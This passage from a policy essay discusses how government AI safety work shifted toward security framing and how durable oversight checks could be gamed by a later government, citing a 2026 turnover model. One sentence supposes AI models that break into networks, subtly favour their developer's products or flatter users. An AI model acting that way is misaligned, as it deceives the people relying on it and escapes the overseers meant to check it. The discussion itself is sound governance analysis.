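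The research that gets dropped is mostly on harms without an attacker. A biased hiring tool can reject thousands of good applicants though nobody intends it to, and a chatbot can give poor medical advice without anyone misusing it. Both the British institute and the American consortium moved away from work on fairness in early 2025. Research on misalignment can continue if researchers treat the model as the possible attacker. That is easier with a model that breaks into a network than with one that subtly favours its developer's products or flatters its users.

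A researcher who adopts the security label to keep a government customer may lose the chance to publish the work or share it with foreign partners.

### When a lasting system serves another government

If safety researchers make a testing system last, a later government could use it for something else. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) examines this danger in a related setting, where governments use AI to make their own administrative decisions. To keep those decisions lawful, officials build checks that pass some actions and flag others. A later government with undemocratic aims inherits the checks and can learn from them, because its officials can revise a flagged action until it passes.

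In the simplest version of the model, the chance that such a government finds a harmful action that passes and lasts long enough to matter is:

1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η*xs*))

Here *x* is the share of official decisions that go through the system, and *s* is how standardised the checks are. The term μ₀ is the risk without the system, and η measures how easily officials can exploit the system. The chance of success is about 10 per cent if the sum in the inner brackets is 0.1, and about 63 per cent if it is 1.

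Standardised checks also make open violations easier to detect. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as the checks mature, in which case further standardisation can begin to increase total risk rather than reduce it.

The model uses no data and does not cover rules for AI developers, but it points to a weakness in the plans for lasting oversight. An agency that can test AI models before release, license auditors and suspend a product could use those powers to punish a developer for its politics or to help a competitor. An existing institution can also take on new aims, as NIST did in 2025 when it changed the terms for its AI safety consortium.

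Peterson recommends limiting how often officials can try out variations, separating the people who evaluate an action from those who carry it out, and making bad decisions quick to reverse. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit on suspending a model resembles the last of these, but the Commerce Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to renew it. The limit would work better if independent evaluators could test the model and publish their results, because an official would find it harder to invent a risk.
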